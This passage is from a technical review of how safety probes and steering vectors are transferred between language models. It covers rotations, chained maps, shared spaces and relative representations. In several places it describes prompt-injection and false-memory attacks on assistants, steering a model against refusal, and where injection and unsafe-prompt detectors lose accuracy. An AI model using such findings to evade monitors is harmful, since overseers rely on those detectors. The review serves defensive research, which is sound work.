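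Lee and Kondor also tested their alignment on a probe it was not built for. They fitted the alignment with a bank of eight probes, then used it to carry a probe for privacy violations. Only 1.4% of that probe's direction lay in the space the bank covers, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.68 on Mistral, compared with 0.93 when carried by an ordinary linear map between whole activations. They count the drop in favour of their method, because users can tell from the low overlap, before they have any labels, that the bank does not support the new probe. They call it a silent failure when a whole-activation map carries such a probe without a warning, but that is an odd label for a probe that works this well on real examples. A link in a chain that is built around one set of probes may therefore be useless for a probe added later, even if a direct map between whole activations would carry it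 well.

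## Chains of two maps put to the test

In principle, a chain of two good maps can lose almost nothing or almost everything. Several experiments in 2026 compared chained maps with direct ones to see how much chains lose between real models.

### Probes on four language models

In November 2026, Alpman and Altun tested chains of two maps on four language models from two families, Qwen (Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B) and Gemma (Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-12B). These give 24 ordered triples of source (A), intermediate (B) and target (C). For each triple, they fitted one rotation from A to B and another from B to C, using separate pools of 600 sentences. They then carried a probe through both rotations and compared it with one carried by a single rotation fitted directly from A to C. All the activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

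The five tasks for the probes were to separate prompt injections (text meant to override a model's instructions) from ordinary prompts, harmful requests from harmless ones in JailbreakBench, database questions from reading-comprehension questions, true statements from false ones in TruthfulQA, and hard problems from easy ones in MATH-500. Retention in the table is relative to the direct map, not to a native probe.

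| Task | Median retention | Worst retention | Direct AUROC, median pair | Worst chain as AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| JailbreakBench | 97.2% | 47.1% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Database questions (SQL) | 99.8% | 95.4% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 95.7% | 63.2% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 95.7% | 47.8% | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The last column is calculated, not measured, on the assumption that the direct map for the worst triple did as well as the median direct map for logistic probes. For JailbreakBench this gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.471 × (0.95 − 0.5), or about 0.71. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in 5% of pairs, compared with 29% for a probe at 0.71.

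The typical chain therefore loses only slightly more performance than a direct map, though the direct map may already have lost a lot. On TruthfulQA, direct transfer keeps only about 57% of the native logistic probe's above-chance AUROC, so a typical chain keeps about 54%.

### Why the median and the minimum differ so much

The median of the 24 results stays the same however badly the 11 worst chains do, so a single poor map could easily go unnoticed. Each map is the first link in two chains and the second link in two others, so a poor one would affect four chains. A poor intermediate model would affect six chains.

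Alpman and Altun's results table gives only the median and minimum for each task, and doesn't identify the chains that failed. In eight of the 24 chains, such as Qwen to Gemma to Qwen, the source and target belong to one family and the intermediate belongs to the other, so it may lack features they share. If all the failed chains were of this kind, users could avoid them by choosing an intermediate from the same family as the source and target. Alpman and Altun have released their code and metrics, so other researchers could check this.

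The tasks offer some clues. In the database task, one of the two classes comes from the same reading-comprehension dataset as the anchor sentences, so the maps were fitted on similar text. Probes for truthfulness and for hard problems are more exposed to matching errors. Alpman and Altun found that directions match better across models when activations vary more along them. The quarter of directions with the most variation on neutral text contains 80% of the squared length of the native TruthfulQA probe, but only 60% of that of the MATH-500 probe. The rest of each probe lies in directions that match less well.

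Some of the gap also comes from how retention is calculated. Losing 0.05 of AUROC lowers retention by about 10 points when the direct probe scores 0.99, and by over 20 points when it scores 0.73. Chance also contributes, because the MATH-500 test has only 54 hard and 54 easy problems. At that size, an AUROC of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the lowest of 24 results is likely to be low partly by chance. Neither effect explains the JailbreakBench result, where the direct probe scored well and the worst chain lost more than half of the above-chance AUROC.

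The experiment also leaves out the harder cases. The table has no chain results for prompt injections from a different dataset or in Turkish, which tested the direct map on text unlike the probe's training examples. Alpman and Altun later added Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 to their direct-transfer tests, but the chains cover only the first four models. All six would give 120 triples, including chains through three families. The study covers only tools that read activations. In preliminary experiments, they tried writing rotated activations or weights back into a running model, but the attempts failed the criteria they had set in advance.

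### Chains between image-text models

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, from February 2026, reports more consistent success with models such as CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA. These models have one encoder for pictures and another for text, and both produce vectors of length 1. The dot product of a picture's vector and a caption's vector measures how well the caption fits the picture.

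The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect rotations between such models. Training pushes the score for a picture and a caption towards the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Two perfectly trained models should therefore reach the same scores, apart from a constant, even if their developers filtered the training data differently. The proof assumes that pictures and captions were filtered independently of each other. If two models also give the same dot products between all pictures and a large enough set of anchor captions, one linear map must connect their picture vectors. Since the vectors have length 1 in both models, and the pictures are varied enough to test every direction, this map must preserve lengths and angles.

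In that ideal case chains are exact. To see how close real models come, the paper compared the product of two rotations with a direct rotation on the image datasets Caltech-101, CIFAR-100 and Oxford Pets. The measures included the average cosine between matching vectors and the accuracy of matching mapped images to class names. The chain did almost as well as the direct map for every triple of models, and sometimes better. The paper shows these results in charts without stating the margins in its text, so they are hard to compare with Alpman and Altun's percentages.

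The paper also mapped vectors from A to B and back, and classification accuracy stayed close to the original model's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with the same data the best rotation from B to A is exactly the inverse of the best rotation from A to B. To avoid this, the paper fitted each direction on its own random 95% of the training pairs. But any two such subsets share at least 90% of all the pairs, so the two maps were still nearly inverse by construction. Comparing the chain with the direct map is a better test, since nothing forces a rotation through a third model to agree with one fitted directly.

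Even so, these chains were an easier test than Alpman and Altun's. They joined the final outputs of models whose training depends only on dot products between vectors of length 1, while most probes read the middle layers of a language model, which aren't constrained in this way. The paper also doesn't mention using separate pictures for the two maps.

In another of its results, a rotation fitted on pictures of pets also worked on Caltech-101, a collection of many kinds of objects, and a rotation fitted on Caltech-101 worked on the pets. The transferred rotation often did about as well as one fitted on the collection where it was tested. If both links of a chain generalise like this, they may not need anchors of the same kind. However, the composition experiment used one collection at a time, so it didn't test this.

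### How a chain can beat a direct map

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* attributes the chain's improvement over the direct map to the intermediate model's "stronger geometry", which it describes as spreading through the chain. But no picture passes through the intermediate model when the chain is in use, so that model can only affect which rotation the chain applies.

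The direct fit gives the rotation with the smallest squared error on its own anchor pairs, so no chain can have a smaller error on those pairs. A chain can still do better on new pictures, or on a measure the fit doesn't optimise, such as classification accuracy.

A small example shows how this can happen with new data. Suppose each model's activation is a rotated copy of a shared two-dimensional signal of length 1, plus noise of its own. If the noise in A has variance σ_A² on each axis and the noise in C has variance σ_C², then fitting the rotation from A to C on N texts gives an angle with an expected squared error of about

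(σ_A² + σ_C² + 2σ_A²σ_C²)/N

The last term appears because the fit multiplies A's activations by C's, and so multiplies noise by noise. Now suppose that B contains the signal without any noise. The first link has an expected squared error of σ_A²/N and the second σ_C²/N, so the chain's total is

(σ_A² + σ_C²)/N

With a noise variance of 1 in both A and C, and 600 texts for each fit, the typical error is 4.7 degrees for the direct map and 3.3 degrees for the chain. If the two links use separate texts, the chain is more accurate even if B has some noise, as long as its variance is below one third. The difference matters less with more anchor texts, because both errors are inversely proportional to the square root of N. A chain is therefore most likely to be more accurate when anchors are scarce, the two end models are noisy and the intermediate is clean.

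*Multi-Way Representation Alignment* found a similar effect when it replaced the single intermediate with a group of models. It trained two networks on such different views of the same data that a direct rotation between them worked badly. It then aligned both to a common reference built using other, well-matched networks. Translation between the original two became steadily more accurate as the group grew.

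Chains can also help when the two ends are far apart but the steps between them are small. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) studied this in engineering, using a series of up to 500 intermediate structures. Neighbours in the series stayed similar even as their similarity to the first structure fell. Around some sensors, the structures from roughly 210 to 300 formed a difficult region, so the paper also built a chain of only four intermediates that skipped it. The method depends on each step being small enough. Someone moving a probe between language models can rarely choose such intermediates, because no smooth series of models leads from Qwen to Gemma.

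### A chain that lost most of the signal

The clearest failure of a chain as a whole is in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, which tested a chain from an image model through one text model to another. The chain found the right text for only 3 of 1,000 images, compared with 13 for the direct map. The test used a single random seed.

The type of map matters here. The paper fitted a map between small sets of coordinates, one set for each model, rather than a rotation between the models' full vectors. To get each model's coordinates, it linked every example to its 15 nearest neighbours and took the 50 or so patterns that change most slowly across the resulting network. This method comes from the study of three-dimensional shapes, where it works well if one shape is a bent but unstretched copy of the other.

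The image model and text models are not related in this way. In the paper, the map from the image model to the first text model had an error of 70 in preserving lengths and angles, compared with less than 0.1 for well-matched shapes. It stretched some patterns and sent several others to the same place, so much of the information was lost before the second map.

Ordinary rotations did much better than the method used in the chain when matching the same image model to the first text model. With 20 anchor pairs, they found the right text for 2.1% of images, compared with 0.9% for the chain's method. With 500 pairs, they found it for 55.5%, compared with 4.3%. The paper didn't try chaining these rotations.

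### Translation through a pivot language

Researchers in machine translation were fitting maps of this kind long before anyone carried probes between language models. They represented each word as a vector, with a separate space for each language. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) traces the history from Mikolov and colleagues, who fitted a linear map between the word vectors of two languages. Xing and colleagues restricted the map to a rotation, and Conneau and colleagues then showed how to fit one without a bilingual dictionary.

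English can act as a pivot between other languages. For example, a map from French to English followed by a map from English to German forms a chain from French to German. This chain can be used in two ways, and each loses different things.

One way to translate French into German through English is to look up the nearest English word first. The French words *ressort* (a metal coil) and *printemps* (the season) both become "spring". The second look-up starts from "spring" without the French vectors, so it has no information for choosing between the German words *Feder* (the coil) and *Frühling* (the season).

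The other way is to multiply the two maps and apply the product to the French vector. If the maps are rotations of the full space, *ressort* and *printemps* remain as far apart as they were in French, so they can still end up near different German words. English can still introduce errors, but only while the maps are being fitted. Its single vector for "spring" mixes the two meanings, so using it as an anchor slightly misaligns the maps.

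The same choice arises with language models. Carrying a probe's full vector through both maps can preserve distinctions that would be lost by replacing the vector with the intermediate model's nearest feature before applying the second map.

### Geometry passed on by training

Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026), in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, also built a chain, but they changed the networks instead of fitting maps between them. They took a large network with fixed random weights, called the guide, and trained a smaller network to reproduce some of its geometry. In one version, the smaller network learned to place pictures close together when the guide did. They then discarded the guide and trained the smaller network in the usual way to classify pictures.

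Accuracy rose by around four percentage points at best. It improved even when the alignment step used random noise instead of pictures, so the benefit didn't depend on anything the guide had learned about real images.

Subramaniam and colleagues tested a chain of three vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They aligned the medium-sized ViT-S to the larger ViT-B, then used the aligned ViT-S as the guide for the small ViT-Ti. ViT-Ti benefited more from this guide than from an ordinary ViT-S with random weights. They conclude that the geometry is "partially compositional", meaning that some of it survives being passed on twice. The comparison shows that aligning ViT-S first was useful, but not how much was lost by going through ViT-S instead of aligning ViT-Ti directly to ViT-B.

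When A, B and C are already trained, what they have in common limits the accuracy of each link, whereas Subramaniam and colleagues could improve a link by adjusting the weights of the network at its far end. Their method also compares only which pictures each network treats as similar, so it doesn't produce a map from one network's coordinates to another's. Someone with a probe for ViT-B would still need to fit such a map before using the probe on ViT-Ti.

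## One shared space in place of a chain

A shared space replaces the intermediate model of a chain with a common coordinate system, and it needs far fewer maps than direct transfer. Connecting six models directly takes 30 maps, one in each direction for every pair, while a shared space takes six, one per model. A seventh model adds 12 direct maps, or one map into the shared space. The shared-space counts assume that each map into the space can be reversed to map back out, as a rotation can with its transpose. Rotations between pairs of models can also be reversed, so for rotations the fair comparison is 15 maps against six. Freely fitted linear maps need a second set of six to map out of the space.

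### Building the space from an average

Something has to define the common coordinates. Generalized Procrustes Analysis, a statistical method from the 1970s that *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* adapts to neural networks, uses an average of all the models. It looks for a rotation Q_m for each model m, and a consensus point u_i for each anchor text i, that minimise

Σ ‖Q_m h_m,i − u_i‖², subject to Q_mᵀQ_m = I

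where h_m,i is model m's activation on text i and the sum runs over all models and texts. Computing the average requires the rotations, and fitting the rotations requires the average, so the method alternates between them:

1. Standardise each model's activations, and pad the narrower models with zeros until all have the same width.
2. Average the models' activations for each anchor text to get a first consensus.
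3. Fit an ordinary Procrustes rotation from each model to the consensus.
4. Average the rotated activations to get a new consensus, and go back to step 3 until it stops changing.

Neither of the two repeated steps can increase the total error, so the procedure settles down, though not always on the best possible solution. A direction then travels from A to C by the map Q_CᵀQ_A. A detour through B gives

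Q_CᵀQ_B · Q_BᵀQ_A = Q_CᵀQ_A

because Q_BQ_Bᵀ = I. Every route between two models therefore gives the same result. (Strictly, this needs models of equal width. A narrower B has no room for the padded coordinates, so a detour through its own activations could lose something.)

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, use essentially the same procedure and call the consensus a barycenter. They placed language models from several families in one space and tested the alignment on 300 texts held out from the fit. For each text, they checked whether one model's activation was nearest to another model's activation for the same text. This was true in 55% of cases for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 97% for Llama3-8B, compared with 0.3% by chance.

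Adding models to a shared space takes little computation. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* started with ten image models and added ten more one at a time, fitting a single rotation for each new model. Classifiers carried between the models were on average 0.002 less accurate than after refitting the whole space.

### Correcting the average

Averaging over many models does little by itself to improve the match between two of them. In one test, *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* embedded sentences from talks in ten languages, using a separate model for each language, and searched for each sentence's translation in another language's space. Direct rotations found the translation 43.0% of the time, and Generalized Procrustes Analysis found it 43.3% of the time. A rotation preserves the distances within a model, so it also preserves any quirks in them that the other models don't share.

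The paper addresses this with a correction after the rotations. For each anchor text, it scales every model's rotated activation to length 1 and averages the results across models to get a consensus direction. It then trains one small neural network, shared by all the models, to turn each model's vector towards that direction. Training penalizes turning a vector by more than a set angle.

| Test | Direct rotations | Generalized Procrustes | With the correction |
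|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, average over language pairs | 43.0% | 43.3% | 50.3% |
| Translations, worst pair | 23.0% | 23.6% | 31.4% |
| Pictures and captions, average over model pairs | 60.2% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Pictures and captions, worst pair | 16.4% | 17.8% | 27.0% |

The correction helps the worst pairs most, but it makes probes and steering vectors harder to carry between models. Because it is nonlinear, a probe trained in the corrected space no longer reduces to a single direction on the target model. The network also maps only from the rotated activations into the corrected space, so there is no obvious way to bring a steering vector back out. The paper tests the correction on retrieval, clustering and picture classifiers.

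The paper also claims that a shared space can improve the match between two poorly matched models. In its test, two small image networks were trained on data in which outlines had replaced 85% of the pictures, and adding more models to the shared space helped to connect them. This is plausibly because each of the two matches the models trained on ordinary pictures better than it matches the other, so those models make the shared average a more reliable target.

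A second experiment removed the clean models and left only two networks in the space. The table gives the accuracy of carried classifiers on a 100-class task as outlines replaced more and more of the pictures.

| Share of outlines | Direct rotation | Generalized Procrustes | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.9% | 71.9% | 64.3% |
| 75% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 56.8% |
| 100% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

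With only two models, Generalized Procrustes Analysis (GPA) and a direct rotation minimise the same error, so GPA's small lead in the first two rows must come from details of the fitting. The correction does harm here because it pulls both models towards an unreliable average. The repair therefore depends on having enough good models in the space, and the shared space can't create a correspondence that none of them supports.

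### When every route agrees and every route is wrong

In the last row of that table, accuracy is close to the 1% expected from guessing, but the shared space is just as consistent as before. This is because the cancellation Q_BQ_Bᵀ = I holds for any rotation, including a random one. If each of six models had a random rotation, all routes between them would agree perfectly, but every tool carried along those routes would fail.

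A shared space removes a check that is available for chains. If someone fits A-to-B, B-to-C and A-to-C maps separately and the direct map disagrees with the chain, at least one of the three is wrong. In a shared space, the direct map and the chain always agree, so comparing them can't expose an error.

A shared space can also fail by discarding a concept that only some models have. Suppose A and C distinguish sincere from sarcastic praise and four other models don't. If the distinction has strength 1 in A and C and 0 in the others, it has strength 1/3 in the average, and its variance there is a ninth of what it was in A. Some methods build a smaller shared space from the directions on which the models agree most, and such a space would probably drop sarcasm. A sarcasm probe carried from A to C through this space would then score at chance. Full rotations drop no dimensions, but the four models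 without the concept still weaken it in the average to which A and C are fitted.

Saha and colleagues measured how much models agree on each picture by averaging the cosine between all pairs of models in the shared space. Typical, uncluttered examples of a category scored high and ambiguous ones scored low, and the ranking was similar for very different groups of models. Agreement between activations also rose with the number of models that gave a picture the same label, whether or not the label was correct. When a detector is carried between models, an average over ordinary anchor texts may therefore hide a poor match on the unusual texts that the detector is meant to catch.

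### One labelled dictionary as the common space

The shared space can also come from a single model instead of an average. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) use the features of one sparse autoencoder trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Each of its about 16,000 features has a description in words. They ran 500,000 text sequences through this model and a new one, then fitted a map from the new model's activations to the features. The map carries the descriptions over to the new model, so a user can pick the features for "secrets and deception", for example, and find the corresponding parts of the new model without training another autoencoder.

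The results depended heavily on the choice of map. In one test, Puri and colleagues took a Llama neuron known to respond to a concept and generated texts about that concept. They described the texts by their Gemma features, mapped the description into Llama, and checked how highly the original neuron ranked. They averaged one divided by the rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. Procrustes maps scored 0.97, a matrix of plain covariances 0.16 and linear regression 0.03. The stated chance level of 0.015 matches a ranking among the 454 neurons that passed their quality checks, which is easier than finding one neuron in a whole layer.

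Carrying individual features was less accurate. Mapped features detected the texts that activate the original ones with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86 across the models in the paper's main comparison. That is far above chance but well short of perfect for a detector meant only to reproduce another.

A larger model may have concepts that Gemma 2 2B's dictionary lacks, and even a perfect map can't provide descriptions for them.

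### Describing a text by its distance to others

Relative representations, which need no fitted map, replace an activation h with a list of its angles to the activations a₁, a₂, … of a fixed set of anchor texts:

r_i = arccos( h·a_i / (‖h‖ ‖a_i‖) )

Rotations preserve angles, so two models that were rotated copies of each other would give the same list for the same text. The list has one entry per anchor, so the models can also differ in width.

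Bakker and Louizos trained probes on these lists in one model and applied them unchanged to another. They used 300 anchors for most tasks and 600 for safety monitoring, and computed the angles from the joined activations of all layers. They chose a source for each target by testing the candidate probes on the other source models and taking the best, without using labels from the target. The table shows average AUROC, with retention relative to a native probe trained on the same kind of list.

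| Task | Native probe, raw activations | Native probe, angles | Carried probe | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct answer, SciQ (science) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | almost 100% |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
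| Solution will be correct, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The first two columns show that describing activations by angles loses little, and it helps on MATH-500. Most of the loss comes from changing models.

On TruthfulQA, the probes from all five other models scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B. A native probe using the same anchors worked well, so the target contained the information and the anchors captured it, but the carried probes read from the wrong place in the shared space. Choosing the source model more carefully couldn't help here because all five failed, and across all targets it raised the average only from 0.725 to 0.731.

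Bakker and Louizos say the loss on TruthfulQA is concentrated in Llama-3.2-3B, but if that model scored 0.50, the other five targets must have averaged about 0.78, still well below the native 0.89. They also found that probes generally transferred worse to targets that answered fewer questions correctly, but low ability can't be the whole explanation. Probes for correct solutions on MATH-500 scored 0.52 when carried to GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from OpenAI, while probes trained on that model scored almost 0.79. Probes for correct answers to the trivia questions averaged 0.94 when carried to the same model.

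The method can't directly carry an old probe trained on raw activations, because the probe has to be trained on angles from the start. It also requires someone to keep a few hundred of the task's training texts and have permission to run them through the new model, because Bakker and Louizos draw the anchors from those texts.

### Direct rotations did better

Alpman and Altun reimplemented this method and compared it with direct rotations on 30 ordered pairs of models. Across four tasks (harmful requests from two datasets, TruthfulQA and hard mathematics problems), rotated logistic probes had a median AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for logistic probes on angles. For mean-difference probes, the gap was 0.19. At a threshold where 5% of safe prompts set off a false alarm, rotated mean-difference probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts in the XSTest dataset, compared with 41% for those based on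 angles.

Part of the problem was that activation sizes vary between layers, in a pattern that differs from model to model. When all the layers are joined into one vector, the layers with the largest activations dominate the angles. Scaling each layer to the same length before joining them raised the logistic probes from 0.71 to 0.735, which closes only a fraction of the gap. The choice of anchors may matter too. Alpman and Altun's standard anchors are neutral encyclopedia sentences, and they found that using unlabelled texts from the task also improves rotations, by 0.047 on TruthfulQA.

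A simpler version that measures similarity at one layer did well on some tasks. On hard and easy mathematics problems it scored 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a rotated logistic probe and 0.80 for a rotated mean-difference probe. But when it was trained on one prompt-injection dataset and tested on another, it scored 0.43, worse than guessing, while the rotated logistic probe scored 0.85. A text's typical similarity to the anchors can shift between models, which makes a probe trained on one model's values inaccurate on another's. Subtracting each model's mean activation raised the score only to 0.61.

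These results favour a direct rotation when both models can run the same few hundred sentences. Alpman and Altun did not test Llama-3.2-3B, so these results don't show what would have happened on that model.

### Averaging directions in the shared space

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) use similarity to anchor texts to carry directions as well as detectors between models. In each of several source models, they take the mean-difference direction for a property such as refusal and describe it by its cosine similarities to 300 anchor activations. They average these descriptions across the source models, then convert the average into a direction in the new model.

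The way back is only approximate. Let Â_m be the matrix whose rows are model m's anchor activations, centred and scaled to length 1. With a single source, and ignoring overall length, the direction in the target is

v_C = Â_CᵀÂ_A v_A

The Procrustes fit starts from the same kind of matrix as Â_CᵀÂ_A but discards its strengths S. Kim and Han's formula keeps S, so it magnifies the parts of a direction along which the anchors vary most. Plain covariances scored poorly in Puri and colleagues' retrieval test, which is a reason to be wary of keeping S.

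Kim and Han compared ten directions across five model families. In the shared space, directions for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. For factual questions and scientific reasoning, Gemma's directions pointed slightly the opposite way. Detectors trained on the other models had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the first four families and 0.74 on Gemma.

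The 0.95 figure is inflated because, for several properties, the positive and negative examples come from different datasets. For toxicity, which scored 1.00, the toxic texts are online comments and the non-toxic ones are news stories, so a detector can succeed by recognising news. Where both classes came from one dataset, the average score was 0.95 for harmful requests, 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for anger versus joy.

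The low scores on Gemma seem partly due to how the shared space describes Gemma's activations, so they don't necessarily mean that Gemma represents these properties differently. Alpman and Altun's direct rotations carried probes for unsafe prompts into two newer Gemma models with a typical AUROC of about 0.97, although the model versions and tasks differ.

Carrying a direction between models weakened steering more than it weakened detection. When Kim and Han switched from a strong push against refusal to an equally strong push towards it in Mistral, the share of replies that a safety classifier judged safe rose by 22 percentage points with the carried direction, 31 with the native one and 3 with a random one. For sentiment and emotion, the carried direction had a little under half the effect of the native one.

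### Averaging several direct transfers

Probes from several sources can be combined without a shared space. Alpman and Altun used a direct rotation to carry a mean-difference probe into the target's coordinates from every source outside the target's family. They then scaled the probes to length 1 and averaged them. The table gives median AUROC over six target models.

| Task | One source | Average of sources | Native mean-difference probe |
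|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.865 |
| Hard mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.780 |

On the three tasks where one source had not already reached the ceiling, averaging closed 38–46% of the remaining gap to the native probe. The absolute gains were small, between 0.006 and 0.018 AUROC. The percentages also exclude targets where a single source already beat the native probe, a choice Alpman and Altun made after seeing the results. Still, averaging beat the typical single source on all six targets for TruthfulQA and MATH-500, and on five of six for XSTest.

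Averaging helps because errors that differ between sources partly cancel. If each carried probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the native probe and their errors are unrelated, the average of four has a cosine of 0.76. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the sources share, so it would do little for a target like Llama-3.2-3B, on which every incoming probe failed.

The method needs a labelled probe on each source and a direct map from each source to the target, so it doesn't reduce the number of maps needed. But it doesn't need many sources. Adding a second family raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.011, and adding a third raised it by less than 0.004. Kim and Han saw the same pattern in their shared space, where average AUROC on Mistral rose from 0.938 with one source to 0.949 with two and 0.956 with four.

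## Probes: properties of the text and behaviour of the model

A probe is trained on labelled examples, and a label can describe either the text or the model's behaviour. A label for whether a prompt asks for help with a burglary describes the text, so it is the same for every model. But given the same prompt, one model may lie, or drop a correct answer because the user disagrees, while another does not, so a behaviour label collected on the source model A may be wrong for the target model C.

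A probe carried from model A to model C can fail by misreading C's activations. If the probe was trained to predict the model's behaviour rather than a property of the text, it may also work as intended but pick out the prompts on which A would have misbehaved instead of those on which C will.

### Labels that the text fixes

Direct maps between mid-sized models work well for input labels. The table gives Alpman and Altun's median results for 12 ordered pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, using a rotation fitted on 600 neutral sentences. Retention is relative to a native mean-difference probe.

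| Task | Native mean-difference probe | Carried mean-difference probe | Retention | Carried logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| Hard mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |

Eighteen further pairs, which added Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, gave similar retention of 87–99%. The truth of a statement is also a property of the text, but a probe can only read the model's representation of it. TruthfulQA collects questions that people often get wrong, and two models may not share the same misconceptions, which could explain the larger loss. Retention on TruthfulQA also depended on the layer, falling to 59% when the layer was halfway through each model instead of 60% of the way.

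These carried probes save little labelling. On XSTest, a native probe trained on four or fewer labelled examples from the target model did as well as the carried one. Matching the carried probe took about 20 examples on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 on MATH-500.

Probes sometimes work on an upgraded model without a map. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four Qwen and Llama base models. Each probe was then run unchanged on two descendants of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the descendants, but AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the training dataset, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on another. The probes still work because the descendants start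 from the base model's weights and so inherit its coordinates.

Probes for hidden instructions also carry across families. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which a document tricks an assistant into storing a false memory about its user. Its probes detect whether a document contains such an instruction, whether or not the model follows it. Probes carried between models with a fitted rotation had AUROCs of 0.74–0.85 for almost all pairs among six models, compared with 0.77–0.88 for native probes. Projecting both models onto their main directions of variation, without fitting a rotation, gave 0.48–0.54, no better than guessing.

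The native probes in that comparison were weaker than the best available. A probe carried from Qwen-3.5-9B to Qwen-3.6-35B scored 0.85, against 0.88 for the native probe, which is 92% retention. But Pulipaka and colleagues also trained a single-layer logistic probe on the larger model that scored 0.96, and retention relative to that probe is only 76%. They also don't mention using separate texts to fit the rotation, so the map may have had the advantage of being fitted on the task's own documents.

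A probe trained on an input label can still transfer poorly. In an informal test on small models, linear maps fitted on 10,000 general texts carried probes between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 71% for recognising sports news, 64% for toxicity, and close to the 50% expected from guessing for sentiment. Between two Llama models, accuracy for sports news was 97%, almost as good as a native probe's. The test covered only one pair of model families, so it can't separate the effect of model size from that of the maps or the chosen layers. Lee and Kondor's sentiment probe worked almost as well after transfer between the larger Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

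### Maps that fit better and carry worse

The fit of Sadeghi and Becker's maps did not predict how well their probes would carry between models. Alpman and Altun compared a rotation with more flexible maps and found that probes can even perform worse under a map that fits better. The table gives their results for mean-difference probes with 20,000 anchor sentences, averaged over the four tasks above.

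| Map | Variance explained on held-out anchors | Cosine between carried and native probe | AUROC of carried probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with one overall scale | 41% | 0.43 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus a neural network | 56% | 0.13 | 0.877 |
| Neural network alone | 63% | 0.07 | 0.852 |
| Ridge map | 65% | 0.09 | 0.871 |
| Kernel ridge (a nonlinear version) | 66% | 0.14 | 0.875 |

The rotation had the worst fit but carried probes best, because it does not shrink the weaker directions. Shrinking them barely worsens the fit on neutral text but can remove much of a probe. The top quarter of directions contains 97.3% of the variance of the anchor activations, so a map that dropped the other three quarters would lose less than three percentage points of explained variance, but it would remove 40% of the MATH-500 probe's squared length.

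Some of the gap in fit doesn't affect a probe's ranking. The rotation alone explains only 23% of the variance. Multiplying its output by a single well-chosen number raises this to 41% without changing AUROC.

A similarity score between the carried and native probes also can't replace a test, because a low score doesn't mean the transfer failed. On MATH-500, the carried probe retained about 95% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC, even though their cosine similarity was only about 0.13. Easy and hard problems can differ along many directions, so two probes with quite different directions can still both rank the problems well.

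A probe that works better on the source model doesn't necessarily work better on the target. Alpman and Altun trained TruthfulQA probes with a strong correction for the scatter within each class, and raised the number of training examples from 30 to 300. Native AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but carried AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.62, because the extra examples let the probe use fine distinctions specific to the source. A mean-difference probe is cruder and relies more on directions of high variation, which match better between models. Tuning on the source model also left logistic probes too free to fit its particular details, which is why they did badly on XSTest.

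The kind of anchor text can matter more than the amount. On prompt injections from an unfamiliar dataset, carried mean-difference probes reached an AUROC of 0.78 with 600 anchor sentences from an encyclopedia-based dataset and 0.85 with 5,000. They reached 0.89 with a balanced set of 600 texts that included code, dialogue and several languages. The mixed set made almost no difference on the four main tasks.

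### When the model decides the label

The two kinds of label can be close. For prompt injection, one label records whether a document contains an injected instruction, and the other records whether a particular model obeys it. In *BASIS* (2026), a probe on attention patterns detected documents with injected instructions with an AUROC of 1.000, even for types of attack missing from its training data. The same paper tested known-answer detection, which gives the model a secret key to repeat and raises an alarm if the key is missing from the reply. This method scored 0.98 on Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, but 0.61 on Llama3.1-8B and 0.50 on Qwen3-8B. A model that resists the attack still repeats the key, so the alarm depends on whether the model obeys the injected instruction, not on whether the document contains one.

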